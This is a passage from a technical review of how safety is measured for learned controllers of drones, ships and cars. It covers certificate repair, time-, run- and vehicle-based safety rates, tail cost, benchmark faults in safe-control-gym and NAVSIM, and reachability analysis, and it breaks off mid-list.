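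They also repaired a Lyapunov function V for the drone together with its controller. V decreased as required 83.13% of the time before the repair and 91.32% afterwards. The repair took 25,000 monitored runs, compared with 1,000 for the barrier function. The condition is hard to meet in traffic because V has to keep decreasing even while the drone flies away from its goal to get around another drone, so V can't simply be the distance to the goal.

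### Repairing only the ship's certificate

The ship's SABLAS controller was already safe close to 100% of the time, but its barrier function was negative, or broke the non-decreasing condition, much more often than the controller was unsafe. Yu and colleagues therefore kept the controller and repaired only the barrier function. In their view, a good barrier function would serve as a proof of correctness, and so give people a better reason to trust the controller than a record of successful runs.

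CertPM monitored 15,000 runs in the first round of repair and another 20,000 in the second, with 2,000 observations per run. In 50 test runs, the repaired function had significantly fewer violations than the original. In a repeat of the experiment on the drone, again with a fixed controller, both barrier scores also improved significantly.

This many runs is practical only in a simulator. The ship's 35,000 runs add up to 81 days of continuous sailing. The drone's 1,000 runs add up to 33 hours of flying, including about two hours in collision if the starting controller flew as it did in the test. PredPM might reduce the damage to a physical drone, since an operator could take over when it issues a warning, but Yu and colleagues did not try this.

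### What the repaired barrier function proves

The drone's scores after repair together show that the certificate is wrong, although each score looks good on its own. In the CertPM row, B was zero or more 100.00% of the time and the drone was in the unsafe set 0.87% of the time, both averaged over the same 50 runs. If each run had 1,200 observations, about 522 of the 60,000 observations were unsafe. Because 100.00% is rounded, B could have been negative in at most three of the 60,000. So at nearly every unsafe state the drone visited, the barrier function had a value that should have meant "safe".

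One such state is enough to break the safety condition and invalidate the proof. All three PredPM rows have the same fault.

The non-decreasing condition also fails about 9% of the time, or roughly 11 seconds in each two-minute run. A failure when B is near zero means the run is about to leave the region, but the condition also fails if B is 10 and briefly falls at 12 per second, which leaves B far from zero. The score doesn't distinguish these cases. In the test runs B practically never became negative, so the failures didn't take the drone out of the region, but the region itself contained the collisions.

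A high score in the two barrier columns is easy to get. The constant function B(x) = 1 is never negative and never decreases, so it would score 100% in both while containing no information about where the other drones are. Only the safety condition rules it out, and neither column measures that condition. The repaired function is not constant, since it sometimes breaks the non-decreasing condition, but the repair may have made it closer to constant. A positive, nearly flat function satisfies two of the three loss terms, and only the flagged unsafe states penalize it.

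A valid barrier function B is negative whenever the drone is unsafe, so the share of time with B ≥ 0 can't exceed the time-based safety rate. The starting networks passed this check, with B ≥ 0 for 87.03% of the time and a safety rate of 93.99%. B was negative for the other 12.97% of the time, long enough to cover every collision, although the table doesn't show whether it did. After the repair, it covered practically none. The controller became much safer, but the barrier function may have become worse at telling safe states from unsafe ones.

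The same check limits what we can conclude from the certificate-only repairs. These repairs leave the controller unchanged, so its safety rate stays the same, and a rise in the time with B ≥ 0 is an improvement only up to that rate. For the ship, "close to 100%" is too imprecise to tell whether the rise is an improvement. Yu and colleagues could have settled this by computing the share of visited unsafe states at which B is negative from the runs they already had.

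For early warnings, PredPM with a threshold of zero relies on B becoming negative before a collision, but in the test runs after the repair, B stayed at zero or above even during the collisions. A positive threshold might still have given a warning if B came close to zero beforehand. The example runs in which v_S gave early warning don't show whether it would have done so for these collisions.

Yu and colleagues disclaim any guarantee and write that their method is best suited to controllers that another method has already trained well, for instance to a safety rate of at least 90%. The drone controller was above that level, starting at 93.99%, and it improved considerably. However, the results don't meet the stopping rule described at the start of the paper, under which the loop runs until the monitor finds no more violations and the networks are then considered repaired. The non-decreasing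 condition still failed 9% of the time, so CertPM would still have found many violations.

Even if CertPM had found no violations, that would not have been a proof, because it checks only the states it observes. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) address part of this problem in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. Their monitor computes a region containing every state the machine could reach within the next few seconds and verifies the barrier conditions where they matter in that region, so it leaves no gaps between readings. Unlike CertPM, it needs a model of the dynamics, but it can still treat the controller as a black box.

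They tested it on a simulated satellite approaching another one. For one of their barrier functions, a network with 8 layers of 16 neurons, a conventional verifier had not finished checking the whole state space after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, within the 0.1 seconds between control actions. For a larger network that the verifier had found invalid, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. They conclude that an incorrect certificate may be good enough in part of the state space. The repaired drone certificate might also be useful in part of its state space, but not around the collisions, where it is wrong.

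Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu propose feeding the violations their monitor finds into the same kind of repair loop. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) object to any repair by further training because it is not guaranteed to finish or even make progress. They instead derive their changes to the controller from a failed reachability analysis. Neither paper revisits the drone or the ship.

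## Counting time, runs or vehicles

The repaired drone's "safety rate" of 99.13% is a share of flight time. Other researchers use the term for a share of runs or vehicles. A controller can score close to 100% on one of these measures and close to zero on another.

### Counting vehicles

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) counts vehicles. Its safety rate is the share of vehicles that never hit an obstacle or another vehicle during a run, so if 15 out of 100 collide at any point, the rate is 85%. This is an agent-based safety rate ("agent" is the field's word for one vehicle in a group). A vehicle that collides once, for a tenth of a second, counts the same as one that collides fifty times. As in the SABLAS tasks, vehicles keep moving after a collision, but here moving safely afterwards doesn't improve their score.

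GCBF+ trains one controller for the whole group, and each vehicle runs its own copy using only what it senses nearby. All the vehicles therefore try to avoid each other, unlike the traffic around the delivery drone. Zhang and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments:

- SingleIntegrator: a point moving in two dimensions, whose velocity the controller sets directly.
- DoubleIntegrator: the same, except that the controller sets the acceleration.
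- DubinsCar: a car-like vehicle, whose turning rate and forward acceleration the controller sets.
- LinearDrone: a drone in three dimensions, with simplified equations in which the velocity follows the command after a lag.
- CrazyflieDrone: a model of the Crazyflie, a real quadrotor weighing about 30 grams. It has twelve state variables, compared with eight for the delivery drone. The learned controller commands a velocity and a turning rate, and a conventional controller works out the motor thrusts.

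A run lasts 4,096 steps. The paper gives a step length of 0.03 seconds for three of the environments, which makes a run there about two minutes long, almost the same as a delivery drone run. For each environment, Zhang and colleagues trained three controllers from different random seeds and tested each on 32 random sets of starting points and goals, so each reported rate is an average over 96 experiments.

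Training used 8 vehicles, and tests used up to 1,024 in an area of fixed size, so the density rose more than a hundredfold. The safety rate stayed above 80% even with more than 1,000 vehicles. This was better than the competing methods, but at 80%, about 200 of the 1,024 vehicles would collide in a single run.

Zhang and colleagues also report a reaching rate, the share of vehicles that arrive at their goals, and a success rate, the share that arrive without ever colliding. The success rate can't be calculated from the reaching rate and the share of safe vehicles, because if 90% of vehicles are safe and 90% arrive, anywhere from 80% to 90% do both. The success rate is useful because one of the methods compared, a hand-designed barrier function with a cautious setting, was about as safe as GCBF+ but left many vehicles short of their goals.

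On real hardware, six Crazyflie drones swapped places 32 times without a collision. The safety rate was therefore 100% whether counted by time, runs or vehicles, but 32 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent.

### An average over time and vehicles

In their 2021 paper on groups of drones, Qin and colleagues also report a "safety rate". They calculate the share of time that each drone is safe, then average over the drones:

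safety rate = (1/N) × (safe share of drone 1 + … + safe share of drone N)

Their theory uses a much stricter definition: a group is safe at a given moment only if every vehicle in it is safe. A group can have a high score and still almost never meet that standard. The best score in the 1,024-drone maze, 99.56%, means that on average four or five drones were too close to something at any given moment. If these violations came from pairs of drones meeting at random, the whole group would be safe only about a tenth of the time.

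The score also obscures how much violations increase with group size. As the group grew from 8 drones to 1,024, the score fell only from 99.99% to 99.56%, but the average number of drones in violation at any moment rose from about 0.001 to 4.5.

The 99.56% can't be compared with an agent-based rate from GCBF+. The agent-based rate would be about 99.5% if the same five drones caused all the violations, but 0% if every drone had one brief violation. *Learning Control Admissibility Models with Graph Neural Networks for Multi-Agent Navigation* (2022) also uses the 2021 measure, and reports 98.9% for 64 drones that chase one another. This means that 0.7 drones were in collision at an average moment, but anywhere from one to all 64 could have collided at some point.

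### From time to runs

The run-based safety rate is the share of runs in which the system never enters the unsafe set. For the delivery drone it would equal the agent-based rate, because only one vehicle is scored. Yu and colleagues do not report the run-based rate, and almost any value of it would be consistent with their time-based rate.

The roughly 522 unsafe observations in the 50 test runs add up to about 52.2 seconds in collision, an average of about one second per run. They could all have come from a single run of 1,200 observations, or every run could have had about ten.

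| Average time in collision, in runs that had one | Runs with a collision | Run-based safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| 52.2 seconds | 1 of 50 | 98% |
| 5.2 seconds | 10 of 50 | 80% |
| 2.1 seconds | 25 of 50 | 50% |
| 1.04 seconds | 50 of 50 | 0% |

All four rows have the same time-based rate. The general rule, for runs of equal length, is:

1 − time-based rate = (1 − run-based rate) × m

Here m is the average share of time spent in collision among runs that had a collision. Since m can't be more than 1, the run-based rate can't be higher than the time-based rate, and it can be far lower if collisions are short.

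Drones that fly straight through one another probably collide only briefly. If a typical collision lasted half a second, the 52.2 seconds would contain about 104 collisions. If these were spread at random over 50 runs, only about six runs would have none. This is a guess, because the drones' speed and the collision distance are unknown, but it shows that a drone with a score of 99.13% might collide on most of its flights.

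The published averages don't prove that the repair reduced the number of runs with a collision. Before the repair, the drone was unsafe in about 3,606 observations, which must have come from at least four runs, so between 0% and 92% of runs were safe. Afterwards, the range was 0% to 98%. These ranges overlap so much that the repair could have replaced a few long collisions with many short ones. It probably did reduce the number of runs with a collision, though, because collision time fell sharply.

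### From one vehicle to a whole fleet

Suppose 100 vehicles each have a 99% chance of completing a run without a collision. If their risks are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent-based rate of 99% would then correspond to a run-based rate of about 37%.

Collisions between vehicles are not independent, though, because each one involves at least two vehicles. If the 100 vehicles can collide only in 50 fixed pairs, each with a 1% risk of colliding, the chance of a clean run is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. In the most extreme case, all 100 vehicles collide in one run out of 100 and the other 99 are clean. The agent-based rate is 99% in all three cases.

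Fleet size also matters. If each of 1,024 vehicles has a 99% chance of avoiding a collision, about ten collide in an average run. The chance of a run with no collisions is about 1 in 30,000 if the risks are independent, and about 0.6% if the vehicles collide in fixed pairs. An agent-based rate describes the risk to one vehicle, which is what its owner would want to know. Someone responsible for the whole airspace would need the run-based rate, or at least the number of collisions per run.

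### How long the run lasts

The run-based safety rate cannot rise as runs get longer, because a run that stays safe for ten seconds was also safe for its first second. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, measured how far it falls by sampling ten million starting states for each of several simulated tasks. They recorded the share of states from which the controller stayed safe for a short horizon and for a full run of 500 steps. In their quadrotor tasks each step is 0.02 seconds, so a full run lasts ten seconds.

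The table shows three of the reinforcement learning methods that the paper compared with its own. The last column is calculated from the short-horizon figure, assuming that the risk per second is constant throughout the run.

| Method and task | Safe over the short horizon | Safe for 10 seconds | 10-second rate if the risk were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESPO, quadrotor in three dimensions | 65.7% (0.3 seconds) | 21.3% | under 0.001% |
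| MBPPO, quadrotor in two dimensions | 99.9% (1 second) | 84.5% | at least 99.0% |
| CAP, quadrotor in two dimensions | 99.5% (1 second) | 99.5% | about 95% |

The prediction is badly wrong for RESPO and MBPPO, in opposite directions. RESPO failed in a third of its runs within the first 0.3 seconds, after which the risk dropped. MBPPO almost never failed in the first second but did later, perhaps because it took that long to reach an obstacle. MBPPO looks slightly safer than CAP after one second but is much worse after ten, so a short test can rank two controllers in the wrong order.

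Wu and colleagues cut off extra decimals instead of rounding up, so a printed 100.0% means that none of the ten million sampled starts led to a failure. This is good practice, since rounding to one decimal could hide up to 5,000 failures. But they describe CAP, which has a rate of 59.2% on the three-dimensional task, as unsafe over 40% "of the time". That figure is a share of starting states, and the share of time spent in the unsafe set may have been quite different.

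The percentage of time that a controller is safe can rise as the run gets longer. A drone that collides during the first second and then flies clear scores 0% after one second and 99.2% after two minutes, although the run is unsafe in both cases.

Even two minutes is short for a machine in regular use. If a drone has a 99% chance of completing a two-minute run safely, and successive runs are independent, its chance of getting through an hour safely is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) avoids ambiguity about duration by defining safety as the probability that every state up to a horizon of K steps is safe, so the figure can't be stated without choosing K.

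### Expected cost

The constrained reinforcement learning methods in the SABLAS comparison measure safety by expected cost. Each step with a violation typically adds 1 to a run's cost, and the methods train the controller to keep the average cost per run within a budget d.

In Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, the tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robots. A run can last 1,000 steps and the budget is 25. For tasks with a single kind of violation, this is a time-based rate in other units, because 25 bad steps in 1,000 is the same as being safe 97.5% of the time. (In the navigation tasks, several kinds of violation can add up within one step, so the conversion is only approximate.)

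A controller can have a low average cost despite rare, severe failures, because good runs offset them. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a controller with no cost in 90 runs and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget, but one run in ten exceeds that budget fourfold. If each unit of cost is one bad step, the controller's safety rate is 99% when counted by time and 90% when counted by runs.

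Many training methods cannot tell such a controller from one that has a cost of 10 in every run. They maximise an expression of the form

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost and λ the price of cost. Training raises the price while J_C is above the budget. Two controllers with the same average cost therefore have the same effect on the price, however differently their costs are spread over runs.

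To measure the bad runs separately, Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained controller 100 times and averaged the cost of the worst ten runs, a measure called the conditional value at risk. They tested five standard algorithms on up to three navigation tasks, and the worst-ten average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only constrained policy optimisation (CPO) had an average cost within the budget, at 19, but its worst ten runs averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of its total cost. Its reward was also low, at 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best methods on the same task.

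Some of the other algorithms had similar average costs but very different worst cases. On one task, FOCOPS had an average cost of 52 and a worst-ten average of 134, while PPO-Lagrangian had 55 and 229. In navigation tasks with many hazards, tightening the constraints made the reward collapse before the worst runs came within the budget. In two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods did bring the worst runs within the budget while keeping a good reward.

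A budget can also make frequent violations acceptable. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) tested a filter that corrects a controller's actions. On running tasks, the filtered controller still exceeded the speed limit on up to 2.4% of steps, which a budget of 25 violations per 1,000 steps would allow. The paper also reports the probability of an unsafe run, where any run with at least one violation is unsafe.

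### Choosing a measure

The time-based rate and the expected cost make most sense when harm builds up with exposure. A motor that runs too hot for ten seconds is probably damaged more than one that runs too hot for one. These measures also change smoothly, so a developer can see from them when a repair has shortened collisions. The run-based rate stays at 0% as long as the controller collides in every run, whether the collisions last a minute or a tenth of a second. Costs that add up over time are also easier to train on. Ma and colleagues point out that safety over a whole run does not add up in this way, so the usual constrained methods can handle it only through a substitute.

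For collisions, the run-based rate is the better main result because it directly estimates how often a controller meets the safety property over the length of the test. The agent-based rate also does this and gets more data from each simulation, but it needs to be reported with the number of vehicles.

The run-based rate also treats a slight intrusion into the unsafe set the same as a long or deep one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this in its tests of a quadrotor performing a loop under a three-metre ceiling by reporting the number of safe runs out of the total, the rate per training seed with a 95% interval, and the worst violation. For one controller trained with a penalty, 47.3% of all runs were safe, but the interval for the per-seed rate ran from 7.2% to 89.7%. This wide interval shows that safety depended heavily on the training seed, which can't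 be seen from the overall percentage alone.

For readers to convert between measures, a paper needs to state the number of runs, their length in seconds, the number of vehicles scored, the distance that counts as a collision and whether a vehicle continues after one. It should also report each vehicle's total time in the unsafe set and time of first violation in each run. Readers can calculate the time-based rate from the average unsafe time. The share of unsafe times that are zero is the agent-based rate, and the share of runs in which every vehicle's unsafe time is zero is the run-based rate. With the times of first violation, readers can also work out what the run-based rate would have been for any shorter test.

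For the delivery drone, this would be a table of 50 rows. Even without the table, Yu and colleagues could have given the run-based rate by reporting how many of the 50 test runs had a collision.

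## Quadrotor tasks and errors in the benchmark itself

Every score so far is valid only if the simulator starts each run where the researcher intended and the scoring code works. In 2026, researchers reported faults of both kinds in two public benchmarks, one with quadrotors and one with cars.

### One test suite for two fields

The quadrotor benchmark is the open suite that Brunke and colleagues released with their survey, and that Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) describe in *safe-control-gym*. It began with three simulated machines:

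- Cart-pole: a cart on a straight track, with a pole that pivots on top of it. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright.
- 1D quadrotor: a drone that moves only up and down. The controller sets the total thrust T, and the height z accelerates at T/m − g, where m is the mass.
- 2D quadrotor: a drone that moves in a vertical plane and tilts by an angle θ. The controller sets the thrusts T₁ and T₂ of two pairs of motors. The sideways acceleration is sin θ (T₁ + T₂)/m, and the vertical acceleration is cos θ (T₁ + T₂)/m − g.

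The 2D drone has to tilt to move sideways, and tilting reduces its lift, so limits on angle, speed and height affect one another. By 2026 the suite also had a 3D quadrotor with four separately controlled motors, and Kushwaha and Biron used it in their experiments.

Each machine has two tasks. In stabilization, the controller holds a fixed state, such as a hover. In trajectory tracking, it follows a moving reference, such as a circle or a figure-eight.

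Yuan and colleagues built safe-control-gym because control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers need different things from a simulator. Reinforcement learning can treat the simulator as a black box, but many controllers from control theory plan ahead by solving the equations of motion, which most reinforcement learning simulators don't provide. Safe-control-gym supplies the equations, cost function and constraints as formulas at the start of each run, and using them is optional, so both kinds of controller can run on the same task with the same score.

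The simulator also reports the value of every constraint at every step. Researchers can imitate a real machine's imperfections by adding noise or sudden jolts to the motor commands or the state measurements, varying the mass or the length of the pole, or applying outside forces such as wind.

The first comparison included a predictive controller that learns corrections to a rough model of the machine. Even when the model badly overestimated the physical parameters, the controller performed as well before any learning as the reinforcement learning methods did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated data. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to the model, which was reasonable despite its errors. The disturbance tests showed that robustness to one disturbance doesn't imply robustness to another. A cart-pole controller trained against an adversary that disturbed its commands coped well with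 random noise in those commands, but less well with a pole of a different length.

### Runs that started outside the limits

Kushwaha and Biron found a fault in safe-control-gym's quadrotor tasks while auditing their own earlier study. Researchers can set the range from which the simulator draws starting states, but for the quadrotor the suite replaced that range with its defaults without warning. As a result, about a third of the 2D runs and two thirds of the 3D runs began with the drone outside its angle limit.

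No controller can make such a run safe. If the first state counts, even a perfect controller would have a run-based safety rate of about 67% in 2D and 33% in 3D. The time-based rate would partly measure how quickly the drone levels out, not just whether it stays within the limits. A barrier function would also prove nothing about these runs, because its condition on the initial state fails.

A second fault in the default figure-eight for the 3D drone was that the reference exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps, so a controller that tracked it perfectly would have been unsafe on those steps.

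Kushwaha and Biron restored the configured ranges and drew every starting state from the middle half of each permitted interval. They also scaled the figure-eight by 0.7, which brought it within the speed limit. These corrections make it possible to succeed in every run, but they leave out starts close to a limit, where a safety filter is needed most.

They then repeated all their experiments and withdrew several claims, including one of a 96.8% reduction in violations on quadrotor tracking. In the corrected 3D tracking test, their filtered controller broke at least one limit on 12.6% of steps, compared with 12.2% for an unfiltered controller trained with the same learning algorithm.

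### Why calibrated margins failed

The filter replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that it predicts to be safe, so it needs a model of the drone. Kushwaha and Biron use a Koopman model, which extends the list of state variables with many functions of them, chosen so that the longer list z changes almost linearly:

z_next ≈ Az + Bu

The matrices A and B come from recorded data, and u is the action. A limit on height then becomes a linear condition on the action, which a computer can check in a fraction of a millisecond.

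Because the model is approximate, the filter adds a safety margin. In the quadrotor tasks, the predicted barrier value at the next step must be at least the margin plus half the current value. For example, if a drone is 1 metre above its minimum height and the margin is 5 centimetres, its predicted height at the next step must be at least 55 centimetres above the minimum.

The usual way to choose the margin is to collect flights from one trained controller, with a little random noise added to its actions, and make the margin large enough to cover 95% of the model's errors. On new flights by that controller, the margins covered about 95% of errors. On flights by other trained controllers, median coverage was 31% for 3D tracking, and the lowest coverage for any quadrotor controller was 3%. Coverage fell as a controller's actions differed more from those in the original data.

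The car driving at a wall shows what went wrong. If the car always follows the rule u = (x − 1)/2, its speed depends entirely on its distance from the wall. With readings 0.1 seconds apart, two models fit the data perfectly:

x_next = x − 0.1u
x_next = 0.95x + 0.05

The first model is correct. In the second, the commanded speed has no effect, so a filter that used it would calculate that braking is useless. No amount of data from this controller can distinguish the two models, because the data never contain two different speeds at the same distance.

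The drone data had nearly the same problem, since only about 3% of the variation in the actions was independent of the state. In one 3D model, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were wrong by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last error reversed the sign, so in the model, more thrust from that motor would push the drone down. Adding much stronger noise during data collection raised median coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 88% and 96%.

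Larger margins compensated poorly for errors in the models. When Kushwaha and Biron kept the faulty models and recalculated the margins from the new controllers' flights, the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13. With margins that large, the motors had too little power to satisfy the height condition reliably.

Low coverage doesn't always cause violations, because the margin only matters when the machine is close to a limit. The filtered quadrotors were that close on at most 3% of steps. Two simulated running robots with a speed limit, Walker and HalfCheetah, were close to it on 69% and 99% of steps. With the calibrated margin, they broke the limit on 31.9% and 72.3% of steps. When the margin kept adapting during training, those rates fell to 2.4% and 0.0%.

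However, the violations were spread over many runs. In a separate test of the adapted margins, 80% of Walker's runs and 28% of HalfCheetah's contained a violation. So Kushwaha and Biron also tested larger and smaller margins on whole runs. They froze the controller, made 300 new runs with each margin, and accepted a margin if no more than 8 runs were unsafe. This bounds the risk of an unsafe run at 5%, with 95% confidence, even if the model is inaccurate. The accepted margins reduced unsafe runs to 0.1% for both robots, but Walker's reward fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because it now moved slowly.

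### Limits without a barrier

The main quadrotor results use two safety scores that can seem to contradict each other. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and SAC-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty for violations.

| Task and controller | Reward | Steps that break any limit | Runs that break a protected limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D tracking, SAC | 220 | 6.3% | 39.2% |
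| 2D tracking, SAC with filter | 214 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3D tracking, SAC | 212 | 12.2% | 2.0% |
| 3D tracking, SAC with filter | 213 | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| 3D tracking, SAC-Lagrangian | 204 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3D tracking, SAC-Lagrangian with filter | 204 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two columns cover different limits, and one counts steps while the other counts runs. The last column includes only protected limits, which are those the filter has a barrier for. In 3D tracking, the only protected limit was the minimum height. The benchmark also scores speed, angle and turning rate, so a drone could break those limits on every run and still have 0.0% in the last column. Kushwaha and Biron don't report how many runs broke at least one limit, protected or not.

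In 3D tracking, the filter also changed almost no actions (0.0% of steps), and the drone stayed above its minimum height even when the filter was switched off after training. The perfect score on that task is therefore weak evidence that the filter works. The 2D result is stronger evidence, because 38% of runs were unsafe without the filter in training and testing, even with the rest of the method in place.

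According to the paper's abstract, the filtered controller earned more reward than the cost-based methods on the 3D tasks. In tracking, however, it violated limits that SAC-Lagrangian stayed within. When Kushwaha and Biron added a penalty for all violations to their own method, it stopped violating the limits but lost its advantage in reward.

Adding more barriers was less successful. Barriers for two of the angles reduced the violating steps to 8.1%, but with one for forward speed, 21% of runs broke a protected limit. A barrier for every scored limit doesn't guarantee safety either. In a task where a wheeled robot runs along a corridor, the filter covered the only scored limit, yet 26% of runs were unsafe. The robot had to turn before it could move away from a wall, and the filter checked only one step ahead.

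When the drone was 5% heavier than in training, it fell below even the protected minimum height in every 3D run with the filtered controller. The same happened when Kushwaha and Biron gave the filter the simulator's own equations for the lighter drone, so the Koopman model was not the cause. In these tasks, thrust can vary by only 10% either side of what the drone needs to hover, and the added weight uses up half of the upward range. Including heavier drones and other disturbances in the 300-run test led to larger margins, and the share of unsafe runs with the heavier drone fell to between 0% and 16%.

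### A loop under a ceiling

A reference trajectory that breaks the limits can be a useful test if researchers choose it deliberately. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* has a simulated quadrotor fly a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres, turning upside down at the top. The loop peaks at 3.5 metres, above the 3-metre ceiling, so about a quarter of it is out of bounds. The drone enters at 4.5 metres per second, and the manoeuvre takes about 2.1 seconds.

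The paper's method, PS2-RL, first trains a backup controller that brings the drone quickly and safely into a small region around a hover, where a simple hand-designed controller provably keeps it. During the loop, the program checks 50 times a second what would happen over the next two seconds under the backup controller, and allows only actions that leave the drone able to reach the hover region safely. A second network learns to fly the loop with this safety layer in place. The drone provably stays below the ceiling if the equations describing its motion are exact and it starts in a state from which the backup controller can recover.

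The comparison covers eight methods, each trained with ten random seeds and tested from 1,000 starting states per seed.

| Method | Safe runs | Worst height above the ceiling | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0 m | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0 m | 1.34 m |
| Barrier filter (CBF-RL) | 100% | 0 m | 3.71 m |
| Shield (MPS) | 100% | 0 m | 1.99 m |
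| High penalty | 99.9% | 0.004 m | 1.14 m |
| Low penalty | 47.3% | 0.62 m | 1.00 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 1.79 m | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 2.41 m | 10.62 m |

A drone that hovered at the centre of the loop would always be 1.5 metres from the reference and never touch the ceiling. The barrier filter and the shield were also safe, but their position errors were larger than the hovering drone's would be. The barrier filter could correct only the thrust and not the turning rates, which made the manoeuvre much harder. The shield switched to its recovery controller while the drone was still far from the ceiling.

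The high-penalty controller is PS2-RL's closest competitor on safety. Only about 10 of its 10,000 runs were unsafe, and the worst exceeded the ceiling by 4 millimetres. PS2-RL's advantage in the benchmark is therefore much clearer in tracking than in safety. PS2-RL also has the advantage of a safety proof, which extends to suitable starting states that nobody tested.

When the researchers removed the safety layer from the best-tracking trained controller, every run went above the ceiling, by 0.49 metres on average, so the network had learned to fly almost the full loop and only the layer had been stopping it. Kushwaha and Biron's 2D tracking controller was unsafe in only 2.1% of runs after they switched off its filter. This may be because they had penalised the network during training whenever the filter corrected it.

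The starting states also favour the proof, because the sampler accepted a start only if the learned backup controller could recover from it. All eight methods used the same sampler. This avoids unwinnable runs, but the 100% doesn't cover the rejected starts. The tests used the same equations as the proof, with no wind, sensor noise or extra weight, and the researchers did not fly a physical drone.

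### How a blind driver beat a human

The second faulty benchmark, NAVSIM, had an error in its scoring code. NAVSIM tests driving programs on recorded traffic scenes. The program outputs a path for the next few seconds, and the scorer simulates a car following it. The score combines collisions, near-collisions, progress and compliance with road rules.

In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested NAVSIM with a program that drives straight ahead as if the road were empty. Over 12,146 scenes, it scored 79.6 out of 100. A second program, which followed the route but also ignored other vehicles, scored 79.2. A replay of the recorded human driver scored 74.0, and PDM-Closed, a program that accounts for other traffic, scored 67.1.

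The error arose when the scorer calculated the car's speed from the proposed path by solving a system of equations. With one combination of numerical libraries, the solution was badly wrong. In one case the car should have started at about 12.5 metres per second, but the scorer calculated −491 metres per second, and accelerations of up to 306,000 metres per second squared. Simulated cars ended up kilometres from the road.

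On its own, this error would have given every program a score near zero. But when the human driver fails a check in a scene, NAVSIM automatically passes the program under test on that check, because a human may have to cross a lane marking to get around an obstacle. The human's path went through the same faulty calculation and failed the road checks in almost every scene, so every program passed them.

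The remaining checks, such as collisions, then decided the ranking. The simulated path typically strayed 68 kilometres for the blind driver, 7 for the human and 4 for PDM-Closed. Their at-fault collision rates were 4.9%, 10.7% and 16.7%, respectively. The blind driver may have won because the fault threw it farthest from the traffic, leaving it little to hit.

Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one part of the scorer at a time:

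| Change | Scenes | Human replay | Blind driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,146 | 74.0 | 79.6 |
| Forgiveness switched off | 12,146 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Speeds taken directly from the path | 12,146 | 88.9 | 13.3 |
| None | 450 | 78.8 | 81.8 |
| Different equation solver | 450 | 62.8 | 43.9 |
| Different library versions, same NAVSIM code | 450 | 98.8 | 12.5 |

Switching off forgiveness exposed the failures it had hidden. The human still came out ahead under the last two changes, which left forgiveness on, so the numerical fault triggered the reversal and forgiveness turned it into high scores. But the corrected scores vary widely. On the same 450 scenes, the human replay scored 62.8 with one correction and 98.8 with another, so Wei and colleagues don't offer any of them as a replacement.

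Wei and colleagues also limit their claim to one scoring mode of NAVSIM version 2.2, on one type of computer with particular library versions. They did not identify the cause inside the library or test whether the fault changes the final ranking in the official two-stage benchmark. Because papers rarely state which numerical libraries they used, nobody can tell how many published scores the fault affected. At least one published two-stage result seems sound, since they rescored it and got 41.74 with the working libraries, close to the reported 41.7, and 0.0 with the faulty ones.

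### Checks that would catch these errors

Two quick checks that need no controller would have revealed the quadrotor faults. Evaluating every constraint at the first step of each run would have revealed the tilted starts, and evaluating the constraints along the reference would have revealed that the figure-eight was too fast. The first check is also worth running on the delivery drone task, since it too draws its starting positions at random.

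A simple check for impossible values, such as a car travelling backwards at 491 metres per second, would have caught the NAVSIM fault. Wei and colleagues also recommend reporting how often forgiveness turns a failure into a pass. For the blind driver, it did so on more than 99.9% of the road and lane checks. A similar figure for a safety filter is the share of steps on which it changes the action, which shows whether the test exercised the filter.

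Another check is to score controllers that should do badly, such as the two blind drivers. If one of them wins, the score is faulty, although Wei and colleagues stress that a blind driver finishing last doesn't prove the score is right. The quadrotor equivalent is a drone that simply hovers. It should track badly but break no limits, so any violation points to a fault in the starting states or the scoring.

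A smaller error, such as a collision distance set 10% too short, could pass all of these checks. To find it, someone would have to write a second version of the scoring code and run both on the same recorded states. Outsiders can do this only if the researchers publish those states.

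## Docking and driving tasks checked by formal verification

A test covers only the runs that are tried, even if the simulator and scoring code are correct. When the equations of motion are known, reachability analysis can cover every run from a region of starting states. It is the usual way to verify a learned controller, and a failed analysis can also show where the controller needs repair.

### Moving a box of states forward

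Reachability analysis follows the control loop with a set of states instead of a single state. The set is usually a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. Each step of the analysis has four parts:

1. Start from a box that contains every possible current state.
2. Calculate limits on the actions that the controller could choose anywhere in the box.
3. Calculate limits on the states that could follow, and draw a new box around them, large enough that no reachable state is left out.
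4. Check whether the new box, or anything the machine could pass through on the way there, touches the unsafe set.

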